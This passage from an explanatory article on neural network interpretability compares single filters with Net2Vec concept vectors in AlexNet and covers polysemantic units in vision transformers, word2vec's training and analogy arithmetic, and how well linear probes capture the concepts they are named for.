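A single filter can also match several concepts. In the fifth layer, Fong and Vedaldi found 13 filters with an IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept. Filter 66 scored 0.21 for horses, 0.21 for sheep and 0.20 for cows. Its strongest matches suggest that it responds to the torso of a farm animal.

Most of the 13 filters group things that look alike, such as dogs and cats, or screens and monitors. Filter 32 responds to pool tables, swimming pools and aquariums, and filter 248 to bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and paisley patterns. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such a filter may detect one coherent pattern that has no obvious name, such as circular swirls for filter 248. If so, the filter has a single meaning, even though we use several words for the things it responds to.

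This kind of sharing is easier to see with Fong and Vedaldi's scoring than with Bau and colleagues', because Fong and Vedaldi don't penalise a "horse" filter for marking sheep in pictures without horses.

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often each filter was the best one for a concept. In segmentation, about 15% of the first layer's filters were the best for at least 20 concepts, while many filters in the other layers were never the best for any. These counts may overstate how much concepts share filters, because the best filter for a concept can still be useless for segmenting it. Filter 19 of the first layer, for example, was the best for 25 concepts. It scored 0.25 for aquariums and 0.21 for swimming pools, which suggests that it responds to something like blue. But its score for waves was zero to four decimal places.

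### Networks trained without labels

Combining filters helped more in networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as tracking objects in videos. In these networks, combinations did five to six times as well as the best single filter, compared with two to four times in networks trained on labelled images. Fong and Vedaldi take this as a sign that concepts are more distributed in networks trained without labels.

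This agrees with Bau and colleagues, who found many texture detectors but few object detectors in such networks. But a large ratio can result from very poor single filters. If the best filter scores 0.02 and the combination 0.12, the combination scores six times as high but still outlines the concept badly. A large ratio therefore shows that single filters miss most of the available information, but not that the network represents the concept well.

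### The problem with showing the strongest examples

Researchers often illustrate a filter with the images that activate it most strongly. Fong and Vedaldi point out that this hides how the filter behaves on other images. The best filter for "dog" or "train" had an IoU of zero on many images of that concept, often because no activation passed the threshold.

A single IoU for the whole dataset also hides the problem. Suppose there are ten pictures, each with a dog that covers 100 pixels. One filter marks 90 of the dog's pixels in three pictures and nothing in the other seven. A second filter marks 27 of the dog's pixels in every picture. Both have an IoU of 270/1,000 = 0.27, though the first misses seven of the dogs completely.

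The images that activate a filter most strongly may not show the concept it detects best. Fong and Vedaldi found that filter 96 was the best filter for "train", yet the first train ranked 27th among the images that activated it most strongly. When they instead ranked images by the combined weights for "train", most of the top images showed trains or similar shapes, including buses and a washing machine.

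To give a fairer picture, Fong and Vedaldi propose sorting a concept's images by IoU and automatically taking one example from each decile. For "dog" and "airplane", the combined masks were informative for most of these images, even in the low deciles, while the single-filter masks made sense only in the higher ones. This comparison makes single filters look better than they are, because the deciles leave out images with an IoU of zero. Anyone using the method should also report the number of images left out.

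### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Bau and colleagues show that a single filter represents a concept better than a random mixture of filters does, while Fong and Vedaldi show that it is usually worse than a mixture trained for the concept. These results are compatible because they compare single filters with different mixtures.

A single filter can be much closer to a concept than any rotated axis and still be far from it. Suppose the ideal direction for "dog" in a layer with 256 filters has a length of 1 and gives its most important filter a weight of 0.5. That filter's axis then has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the ideal direction, which is an angle of 60 degrees. A random direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.06, positive or negative, and even the best of 256 rotated axes would reach only about 0.2.

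For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi tested whether a filter's IoU on its own correlated with its weight in the combination of filters, counting negative weights as zero. The correlation was statistically significant for 47% of concepts in the first layer, 69% in the second, and about 80% from the third layer on. Filters that detect a concept well on their own therefore tend to contribute more to the combination.

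With 256 filters, though, a correlation of about 0.16 is significant at the level Net2Vec used. The threshold is about 0.32 for the first layer, which has 64 filters, so part of the rise between layers may come from having more filters. Setting negative weights to zero also leaves out filters that help by ruling a concept out, like filter C in the earlier three-filter example.

Bau and colleagues expected networks to spread some concepts over several units, and their examples include a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs. The disagreement with Net2Vec is about how to study a network. Labelling a layer's filters is useful for a quick overview of what the layer has learned. To find out how well it encodes a particular concept, a researcher needs to combine filters, since the best single filter may miss most of the examples.

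### Units with unrelated meanings

Researchers now call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an example from models that process images and text, a unit that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. It also describes a unit that responds to the related concepts of airplanes and airports, in both pictures and words.

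It is hard to tell whether such a unit really has two meanings. One well-known unit responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) says the two might share some subtle visual feature, but considers it more likely that separate features use the same unit. The same question applies to filter 66, although a shared feature is much more plausible for horses and sheep.

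One way to decide whether a unit stands for a single concept is to look at what makes it respond. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. If these shared a feature, the same units in the layer below should activate the unit each time. DUNE takes the images that activate a unit most strongly, measures how much each unit in the layer below contributes, and groups images with similar contributions. It then splits the unit into one subunit per group.

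For example, suppose a unit has weights of 2, 3 and 1 on three units below it. Dogs activate it mainly through the first, violins mainly through the second, and both activate it equally through the third. DUNE creates a dog subunit with the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a violin subunit with the weights (0, 3, 0.5). The two subunits always add up to the original unit, so the network's output doesn't change.

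Bağcı and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. A score for how closely a unit's strongest examples resemble one another rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits. A score for how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across all images rose from 10.5 to 34.1. This is good evidence that many of the original units combine signals with different origins. It doesn't prove that each group is a concept, since one concept could reach a unit by several routes, such as dogs seen from the front and from the side.

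Convolutional networks have polysemantic units too. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) measured how clearly the examples that most strongly activate a ResNet-50 unit fall into separate groups that people can name. Later layers scored much higher than earlier ones. Filters may therefore have several meanings most often in the same layers where single filters best match objects.

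### Labelling the units of vision transformers

Researchers still label single units in newer networks, though Network Dissection doesn't directly apply to transformers, which have no convolutional activation maps. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts it by placing each patch's activation at the patch's position in the image. It compares the resulting labels with those from CLIP-Dissect, which doesn't need outlines. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to find the word that best fits the images that activate a unit. It gave more varied labels for two of the three networks, including the transformer, so what a unit appears to detect depends partly on the method.

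Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, applied CLIP-Dissect to four vision transformers, with 20,000 common English words as possible labels. As in AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the early layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the later ones. The pattern could have been different in transformers, because they can compare distant parts of an image even in the first layer.

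They also found that many units shared a label. In the first layer of one transformer, "green" was the best label for 19 units, so even a concept that simple doesn't correspond to just one unit. Each early layer had fewer than 100 different labels, and the late layers had about twice as many.

These results cover fewer than half of the units. Each layer has 768, and Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the labels that fitted better than the layer's average, which left about 310 to 330. An earlier user study by CLIP-Dissect's developers found that 20% to 30% of units have no simple label. Because the method gives each unit one word, it can't show whether a unit also responds to something else.

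### Testing units on people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports the largest human test of single units, with over 130,000 responses covering 767 units in nine models. For each unit, people saw the images that activated it most and least strongly, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Units in larger or more capable models weren't easier to understand.

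Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can often pass this test without understanding the unit. For two of the nine models, they repeated the test with images from the middle of the unit's activation range instead of the most strongly activating ones. These images reveal little about what the unit detects, so people should have scored 50%. Participants instead scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by working out what the unit does not detect.

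In the original study, people scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Measured against the new baselines, the transformer does better, scoring 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for the ResNet-50. The original test also used only the extremes of each unit's range, so it has the same weakness that Fong and Vedaldi criticised.

### Are units still worth studying?

Because so many units are polysemantic, researchers have increasingly turned to other directions in activation space, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). For their human study, Colin and colleagues used directions found by sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. But in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence inconclusive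 on whether these directions are easier to understand than the original units.

Recent work on language models has renewed some interest in single units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied the units in the MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each word separately. They found that about 100 of these units are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Describing the computation with units took no more elements than describing it with sparse autoencoders. In another task, a model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of units represented the step from the city to the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

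*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings for arithmetic, where small sets of units apply rules of thumb such as detecting whether a number falls in a certain range.

Godfrey and colleagues' explanation may account for part of the contrast with vision transformers. Units inside an MLP block pass through an activation function, such as ReLU, that acts on each unit separately. Dorszewski and colleagues and Bağcı and colleagues examined the blocks' outputs, which have no such function after them, so there is less reason to expect concepts to line up with single units. But activation functions can't fully explain the contrast, because ResNet-50 has ReLU and many of its units are still polysemantic. The language model results also concern small groups of units, from a handful to about a hundred, rather than one unit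 per concept. Similarly, Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts in AlexNet needed more than one filter but far fewer than the whole layer.

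## In what sense are concept vectors like word embeddings?

Fong and Vedaldi treat Net2Vec's lists of filter weights as embeddings, a term they borrow from research on language. An embedding represents each item in a collection, such as each word in a vocabulary, by a vector whose position relative to the others carries information about the item. Researchers can find related words by comparing the angles between their vectors and solve some analogies by adding and subtracting the vectors. Fong and Vedaldi tried the same operations on the vectors for concepts such as "dog" and "grass".

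### How word2vec learns its vectors

The best-known word embeddings come from word2vec, a program by researchers at Google. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced its skip-gram method, which learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. With a range of two words on each side, the word "chased" in "the dog chased a red ball" yields four training pairs, with "the", "dog", "a" and "red". Mikolov and colleagues used a range of up to ten words and sampled the closer ones more often.

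Every word has two vectors, a word vector for when it is in the middle and a context vector for when it is one of the neighbours. The skip-gram method computes the probability of finding the context word c near the word w as

P(c | w) = e^(w·c) / Σ_u e^(w·u)

where w and c also stand for the two words' vectors, and the sum covers the context vectors of the whole vocabulary. This is the same softmax formula that turns an image classifier's logits into probabilities. Training adjusts all the vectors to raise the probability of the neighbours that really occur in the text.

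A vocabulary can have anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million words, so computing this sum for every training pair is impractical. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced the prediction with an easier task called negative sampling. For each real pair, the program draws k random context words n₁ to n_k and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. It maximises

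log σ(w·c) + Σ_i log σ(−w·n_i)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The first term rewards a large dot product for the real pair, and the others reward negative dot products for the random pairs. Between 5 and 20 random words work well for small datasets, and 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones.

Words that appear in similar surroundings tend to get similar vectors. "Dog" and "cat" both occur near "fur" and "vet", so both word vectors need large dot products with the context vectors of "fur" and "vet". After training, researchers usually keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors.

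### What the dot product means

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products this training aims for. The answer involves pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

Suppose a text yields a million word pairs. "Bicycle" is the middle word in 1,000 of them and "wheel" is the neighbour in 500. If the two words were unrelated, we would expect them to appear together 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 times. They appear together 20 times, which is 40 times as often, so their PMI is log 40 = 3.69.

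With k = 5, training meets the real pair 20 times and a randomly drawn copy of it about 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 times. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is therefore 20/22.5 = 0.89. The sigmoid gives 0.89 when the dot product is 2.08, which is the PMI of 3.69 minus log 5. In general, the ideal value is

w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Word2vec can reach this ideal for every pair only if the vectors have enough dimensions for training to set each dot product independently. In practice they have a few hundred dimensions for a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so the dot products are a compromise between pairs. Errors on frequent pairs add more to the loss, so training fits those pairs more closely.

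The formula applies to a word vector and a context vector, but researchers compare two words using the cosine similarity of their word vectors. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that training makes this value large for similar words.

### How "king − man + woman" is scored

Mikolov and colleagues tested the vectors with 19,544 analogy questions, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" They computed king − man + woman and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. An answer counted as correct only if it was exactly the expected word, here "queen". With 640-dimensional skip-gram vectors trained on 320 million words, accuracy was 55% on questions about meaning and 59% on questions about grammar. The vocabulary had 82,000 words, so guessing would almost never succeed.

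However, the program leaves the three words in the question out of the search. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote the calculation in a way that helps to show why this matters. If all the vectors have length 1, the best answer is the word x with the highest total of

cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

With some invented but plausible similarities, "king" itself would win:

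| Candidate | Similarity to "king" | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| queen | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector that is still closest to "king", because "man" and "woman" are so similar. The program returns "queen" only because it isn't allowed to repeat an input word. The same rule excludes some sensible answers, such as "doctor" for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?"

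The table also shows that "queen" gets most of its total from being close to "king", while the gender terms add only 0.10. A word can therefore be the right answer mainly because it is a near neighbour of one of the inputs.

Levy and Goldberg also tried a score that ignores nearness and measures only how closely the direction from "king" to the candidate matches the direction from "man" to "woman". On the Google questions, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 14.5%. This drop doesn't prove that the directions are meaningless, because a search by direction alone can find a feminine word unrelated to royalty. On another test, where the candidates were already related pairs, direction alone got 45%, against 38% for the usual score.

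Nearness can also produce wrong answers. For the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the program returned "Mosul", a large Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq". The similarity of "Mosul" to "Baghdad" outweighed its lower similarity to "England". Levy and Goldberg reduced such errors by multiplying and dividing the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, which raised accuracy to 66.7%. Even so, accuracy was 91% on questions about the capitals of well-known countries but only 15% on questions about currencies.

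Tal Linzen, Anna Rogers, Malvina Nissim and their colleagues have since made similar criticisms of the analogy test. Word vectors contain regular differences, but the famous example makes those differences look more exact than they are.

### Why differences between words line up

The regularities come from the text more than from word2vec. Levy and Goldberg built much simpler vectors directly from word counts, with one axis for each context and the PMI as the coordinate (or zero if the PMI was negative). Using the multiplying score, they answered 68.2% of the Google questions correctly with these vectors, slightly more than with word2vec's vectors.

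The PMI formula suggests how this can happen. If the dot products have their ideal values, subtracting one word vector from another gives

(king − queen)·c = PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [ P(c | king) / P(c | queen) ]

for every context word c. The constant log k cancels. The difference between the vectors therefore depends on how much more common each context word is near "king" than near "queen". Suppose "she" is eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", and also eight times as common near "woman" as near "man". Suppose too that "crown" is equally common near "king" and "queen", and equally common, though rare, near "man" and "woman". If such ratios match for all the context words, king − queen equals man − woman.

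*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why the ratios should match. Its model represents a word as a list of attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, each with the value +1 or −1. Each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby, so how often two words occur together, compared with chance, is a product of one factor per attribute.

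Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each attribute contributes the same amount whatever the word's other attributes are. If the first coordinate stands for "royal" and the second for "female", "king" is (1, −1), "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (−1, 1). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" is (1, −1) − (−1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1), which is "queen". Korchinski and colleagues prove that embeddings built from the PMI follow this arithmetic exactly if they have enough dimensions.

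The model also explains why the vectors still solved the analogies almost as well after Korchinski and colleagues removed the direct co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen" from Wikipedia's word counts. An attribute such as gender affects how a word occurs with thousands of other words, so deleting a few pairs hardly changes the overall pattern.

Real words fit the model only roughly. Some words, such as "bank", have several meanings. Some attributes make sense only for certain words, and others, such as the time of year, have more than two values.

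### Circles and trees

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to attributes that vary continuously. Karkada and colleagues observed that how often two months occur together, compared with chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that word embeddings then place the months on a circle, apart from smaller ripples in other dimensions. If the angle θ is a month's position in the year, the month's two main coordinates are proportional to cos θ and sin θ. They found this circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. As with the analogies, the pattern survived when they removed all sentences in which two months occur together.

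A circle of months is just as regular as the parallelogram formed by "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", but subtracting each month from the next gives a different vector at each point on the circle. The step from January to February, for example, points the opposite way from the step from July to August. No single vector therefore stands for "one month later", and july − january + february would not give August.

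Hierarchies produce another pattern in embeddings. The WordNet database arranges words by category, with "owl" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) found that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. The paper derived from this that the strongest directions in an embedding should separate broad groups and weaker ones should separate narrower groups. In a small family of words for living things, one direction separated animals from plants, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. The same order appeared in word2vec's vectors and in the vectors that Google's language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words.

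*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) generalises the argument about months to other symmetries. For example, the relationships among major and minor chords in music lead to embeddings arranged in the circle of fifths.

### What concept vectors share with word vectors

Net2Vec gives each concept a vector, as word2vec does for each word, and both measure similarity by the angles between vectors. Their training is also closely related. With negative sampling, word2vec applies the sigmoid to the dot product of a word vector and a context vector to estimate whether the two words occurred together in the text. Net2Vec's classification version applies it to the dot product of a concept vector and an image's averaged activations, plus a constant, to estimate whether the image contains the concept.

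Both are therefore forms of logistic regression. If we froze word2vec's context vectors and trained only the word vector for "dog", the procedure would be nearly the same as training Net2Vec's vector for "dog". The concept corresponds to the word, and the image's activations correspond to the context vector. The remaining differences would be the constant term and the way each method chooses its "no" examples.

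But word2vec learns its context vectors together with the word vectors, so the words jointly shape the space they end up in. Net2Vec's concept vectors are the weights of separate classifiers in a space that AlexNet has already learned. Adding the concept "zebra" to Net2Vec would leave the vector for "horse" unchanged, whereas adding a lot of text about zebras to word2vec's training data could change the vectors for both "zebra" and "horse".

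Net2Vec is also limited to the labelled concepts in its probe dataset. Word2vec takes its real word pairs from the text and generates the false ones, so it can learn a vector for any word that occurs often enough.

Net2Vec's vectors are easier to interpret than word2vec's in one respect. Each coordinate is the weight on a particular filter, so a large weight identifies a filter that researchers can examine. Word2vec's coordinates have no such meaning, because rotating all the word and context vectors together would leave every dot product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged.

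The theories of word analogies don't carry over directly to Net2Vec, because they start from words that occur together in text. Net2Vec fits each concept separately, and no step in its training makes grass − green match sky − blue, so only measurements can show whether the two differences match. If they did, that would suggest that AlexNet encodes colour in a similar way for different things.

### Which concepts are neighbours in AlexNet?

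Fong and Vedaldi looked up the nearest neighbours of several concepts in AlexNet's fifth layer. These are some of the results, with cosine similarities:

| Concept | Nearest in segmentation | Nearest in classification |
|---|---|---|
| dog | cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73, ear 0.72, tail 0.72 | muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52, nose 0.47, torso 0.44 |
| house | building 0.77, henhouse 0.62, balcony 0.56 | path 0.56, dacha 0.54, hovel 0.54 |
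| wheel | bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54 | headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52 |

Net2Vec suggests that segmentation vectors group things of the same kind, such as dogs and cats, while classification vectors group things that belong together, such as a dog and its muzzle. The scene "bedroom", which has only a classification vector, fits the classification pattern. Its nearest neighbours are "headboard" (0.90), "bed" (0.85) and "pillow" (0.84).

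The division is only rough. In segmentation, three of the five nearest neighbours of "dog" are parts of an animal, and the nearest neighbour of "wheel" is "bicycle".

The training tasks may explain much of the difference. The segmentation vectors for "dog" and "cat" are each trained only on pictures that contain their own concept, so they can rely on the same filters for fur and animal heads without any penalty. In classification, a picture of a cat without a dog is a negative example for "dog", which pushes the two vectors apart. This happens less with "muzzle", since many of the pictures with a visible muzzle also show a dog. AlexNet's activations are the same in both tasks, so the change in neighbours comes from the task Net2Vec uses to train the vectors.

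Small differences between these similarities, such as that between 0.73 for "horse" and 0.72 for "ear", probably mean little, because repeated training runs can produce noticeably different vectors for the same concept.

### Clusters of concepts

To get an overview of all the concepts, Fong and Vedaldi grouped the vectors with K-means clustering. This method places K centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. They used 50 clusters for the 682 segmentation vectors and 75 for the 1,189 classification vectors. Before clustering, they scaled the vectors to length 1, then whitened them, which removes correlations between the axes and gives every axis the same spread.

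Some of the clusters make immediate sense. One segmentation cluster consists of "ear", "neck", "tail", "muzzle", "dog", "cat", "horse", "sheep", "cow", "animal", "fur" and "elephant". Another contains "mountain", "rock", "cliff", "ruins", "trench" and "badlands". In classification, "dog" and "cat" are in a cluster with parts of the head and body, while "horse", "sheep" and "cow" are in another with "rope", "snow" and "straw".

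Fong and Vedaldi also plotted the vectors for 20 common objects using t-SNE, a technique designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together when they are plotted in two dimensions. In the segmentation plot, animals formed one group and vehicles another. The classification plot also divided the objects by their usual surroundings, with farm animals separate from indoor pets, and birds grouped with airplanes as things found in the sky.

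The full list of clusters is less orderly than these examples. It includes a segmentation cluster of more than 100 concepts, among them "teapot", "aircraft carrier", "rifle", "bread" and "bathrobe". Many of these are small or rare objects, which Net2Vec has trouble learning, so the cluster may be largely a collection of poor vectors. One classification cluster contains both pool tables and swimming pools. The network may represent the two similarly, since a single filter in this layer also responds to both, but their names also share the word "pool", and some of the labels may be wrong.

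Another problem with "pool" in word2vec is that each spelling has only one vector, which has to cover both the game and the water. In a probe dataset, the two meanings can in principle have separate labels, and so separate vectors, if the people who label the images distinguish them.

### Does arithmetic work on concepts?

Fong and Vedaldi give four examples of arithmetic with segmentation vectors from the fifth layer:

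| Calculation | Five nearest concepts |
|---|---|
| grass + blue − green | sky 0.17, patio 0.10, greenhouse 0.10, purple 0.09, water 0.09 |
| grass − green | earth 0.22, path 0.21, brown 0.18, sand 0.16, patio 0.15 |
| tree − wood | plant 0.36, flower 0.29, brush 0.29, bush 0.28, green 0.25 |
| person − torso | foot 0.12, hand 0.10, grass 0.09, mountain pass 0.09, backpack 0.09 |

The first is the analogy "green is to grass as blue is to sky", which has the same form as "king − man + woman". "Sky" is clearly ahead of the other candidates, and "earth", "path" and "sand" are reasonable matches for grass without its green.

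However, the similarities are very low. A cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so the result of the calculation is almost at right angles to "sky". In a space with 256 dimensions, the best match among 682 random directions would typically reach about 0.2. The evidence is therefore that the best match was "sky", which would rarely happen by chance among so many concepts, and not the value of 0.17 itself.

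None of the inputs appear among the answers, and Fong and Vedaldi don't say whether they excluded them. We can check this for the subtractions. If "grass" and "green" have length 1 and their cosine similarity is s, then

cos(grass − green, grass) = √((1 − s)/2)

If s were 0.5, "grass" would score 0.5 and rank above "earth", at 0.22. It would fall below the fifth answer, at 0.15, only if s were above 0.95. "Person" would drop out of the last list only if its similarity to "torso" were above 0.98. The highest similarity in Fong and Vedaldi's table of nearest segmentation concepts is 0.86, between "wheel" and "bicycle". Fong and Vedaldi therefore almost certainly excluded the inputs from the possible answers, as Mikolov and colleagues did.

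The same is probably true of the first calculation. If its three vectors were at right angles to one another, "grass" and "blue" would each score 0.58, more than three times the score of "sky".

Many of the answers could also rank highly simply because they were already close to one of the inputs. Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation clusters put "sky" together with "blue", so "sky" may rank first largely for this reason. Four of the five answers to grass − green, all except "brown", are in the same cluster as "grass", and all the answers to tree − wood except "flower" are in the same cluster as "tree". The clusters come from whitened vectors, though, so they don't exactly reproduce the similarities used in the arithmetic.

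Fong and Vedaldi chose these four examples and report no accuracy rate, so we don't know how often such calculations fail. A proper test would use a list of questions fixed in advance, such as matching things to their usual colours or animals to their parts. It would measure how many answers are correct, both with and without the input concepts as candidates, and compare this with how many are correct when the answer is just the nearest neighbour of one input. The arithmetic would add nothing if grass + blue − green found "sky" no more reliably than "blue" did alone.

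Until someone runs such a test, the examples are weak evidence that differences between concept vectors have a consistent meaning. The evidence that nearest neighbours are meaningful is much stronger, because the similarities are high and the complete clusters contain many sensible groups that nobody hand-picked.

### Comparing 24 embedding spaces

Embeddings also make it possible to compare different networks. Fong and Vedaldi measure the similarity between pairs of concepts, such as "dog" and "cat", within each network, and then compare the networks' tables of similarities. They can't compare the vectors coordinate by coordinate, because filter 66 in one network doesn't correspond to filter 66 in another, and the vectors may have different lengths.

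If the rows of W are the concept vectors of one network, scaled to length 1, the table of all their cosine similarities is

d(W) = W Wᵀ

The distance between embedding spaces i and j is the sum of the squared differences between their tables:

D_ij = ‖d(W_i) − d(W_j)‖²

Suppose one network has similarities of 0.8 for dog and cat, 0.1 for dog and car, and 0.1 for cat and car. Another has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for the same pairs. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.01 and 0. Each pair appears twice in the table, so the distance is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Adding up the differences in a single row, such as the one for "dog", shows how differently the networks treat that concept.

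Fong and Vedaldi compared 24 spaces in this way, using the 501 concepts that had vectors in every space. Twenty-two of the spaces came from 11 networks, each of which supplied one space of segmentation vectors and one of classification vectors. The other two came from WordNet and word2vec. Six of the networks were versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, with each architecture trained once on objects and once on places. The other five networks had learned without human labels.

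WordNet has no vectors, so Fong and Vedaldi constructed them. Each concept's vector has one coordinate for each of 1,664 WordNet entries, set to 1 if the entry is on the concept's path through the hierarchy and 0 otherwise. In a simplified version, "dog" would have a 1 for "thing", "animal" and "dog", and "cat" would have a 1 for "thing", "animal" and "cat". "Dog" and "cat" share two of their three entries, so their cosine similarity is 2/3. "Car", with a 1 for "thing", "vehicle" and "car", would have a similarity of 1/3 to either animal.

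The classification vectors were closer to WordNet and word2vec than the segmentation vectors were. Classification vectors from networks that had learned by tracking objects in videos or from sound were quite different from the rest. Colours had similar relationships in WordNet and in the image networks. Materials differed most between the network trained with sound and both WordNet and word2vec.

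It makes sense that classification vectors resemble word2vec's, since both depend on which things tend to appear together, in a picture or in a sentence. It is more surprising that they are also close to WordNet, which groups things by kind, because the nearest neighbours of "dog" suggested that segmentation vectors do this better than classification vectors.

The distance formula may be part of the reason, because it depends on the overall level of the similarities as well as their pattern. Suppose the similarities between different concepts are all exactly 0.2 higher in one space than in another. The pattern is the same, but with 501 concepts the distance would be 501 × 500 × 0.04 = 10,020. If segmentation vectors are generally more similar to one another than classification vectors are, they could end up farther from WordNet for this reason alone. Correlating the tables instead of subtracting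 them would remove this effect.

The word2vec space was also a weak standard for comparison. Fong and Vedaldi trained it with 100 dimensions on the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, which is less than 20 million words. When Mikolov and colleagues tested another version of word2vec, its accuracy on analogy questions was only 19% with 100 dimensions and 24 million training words, compared with 50% with 600 dimensions and 783 million words. A network's distance from this space therefore reflects errors in the small word2vec model as well as any real difference between what the network learned from pictures and what people write.

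## Does a concept vector mean what its label says?

We can learn about a network by comparing its vectors for "dog" and "cat" only if those vectors represent dogs and cats. A vector's label comes from the probe images, and if most of the horses in those images are on grass, the vector for "horse" may partly represent grass.

The usual safeguard is to check the classifier's accuracy on new images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much this check proves. For each of 148 kinds of object from Broden, they trained a linear classifier on a late layer of a ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran the "horse" classifier, for example, on more images without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them as horses. They trained a new classifier to tell these 50 images from other images without horses.

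The new classifier could recognise horses even though its training images contained none. Averaged over the 148 objects, classifiers trained on false alarms were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents its concept. It is less clear how much of the ordinary classifiers' success came from the surroundings. Those classifiers picked out the false alarms, so the two vectors were bound to be somewhat similar, and some false alarms may have shown animals that share real features with horses, such as legs and manes.

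The ordinary vectors also carried some meaning. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moving towards "dog" raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, and that of most other classes close to 50% of the time.

### The direction that separates best

A classifier's weights can miss the concept's direction even when nothing else is correlated with the concept. Suppose a concept raises one unit's activation by 1 and leaves another's unchanged, so its direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that the picture's brightness, which is unrelated to the concept, raises or lowers both activations by the same amount. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the effect of brightness, so the weights (1, −1) separate the images better than (1, 0). But (1, −1) is 45 degrees away from the concept's direction, and moving along (1,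 −1) lowers the second activation, which adding the concept to a picture would not do.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, avoid this by reversing the prediction. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict each activation from the label. The best-fitting vector is

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

where a stands for the activations and t is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others. The covariance, cov, measures how much each activation rises and falls with the label, and var(t) is the variance of the label. With yes-or-no labels, the formula simplifies to

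h = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

This is the same difference of averages that ConEx uses and that Wenkmann and Garreau recommend for its stability. Pahde and colleagues call it a pattern-CAV. With enough images, any variation unrelated to the label averages out.

Pahde and colleagues illustrate the problem in two dimensions. Points without the concept are centred on (0, 0) and points with it on (1, 0), with equal random scatter in every direction. They then add more scatter along a slanted line. The difference of averages still points along (1, 0), but the classifier's weights now point in a different direction, which reduces the effect of the added scatter. If the line rises at 45 degrees, the added scatter has a variance of 1, and the original scatter has a variance of 0.1 along each axis, their formula gives best weights in the proportion (1,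 −0.83), about 40 degrees from the true direction.

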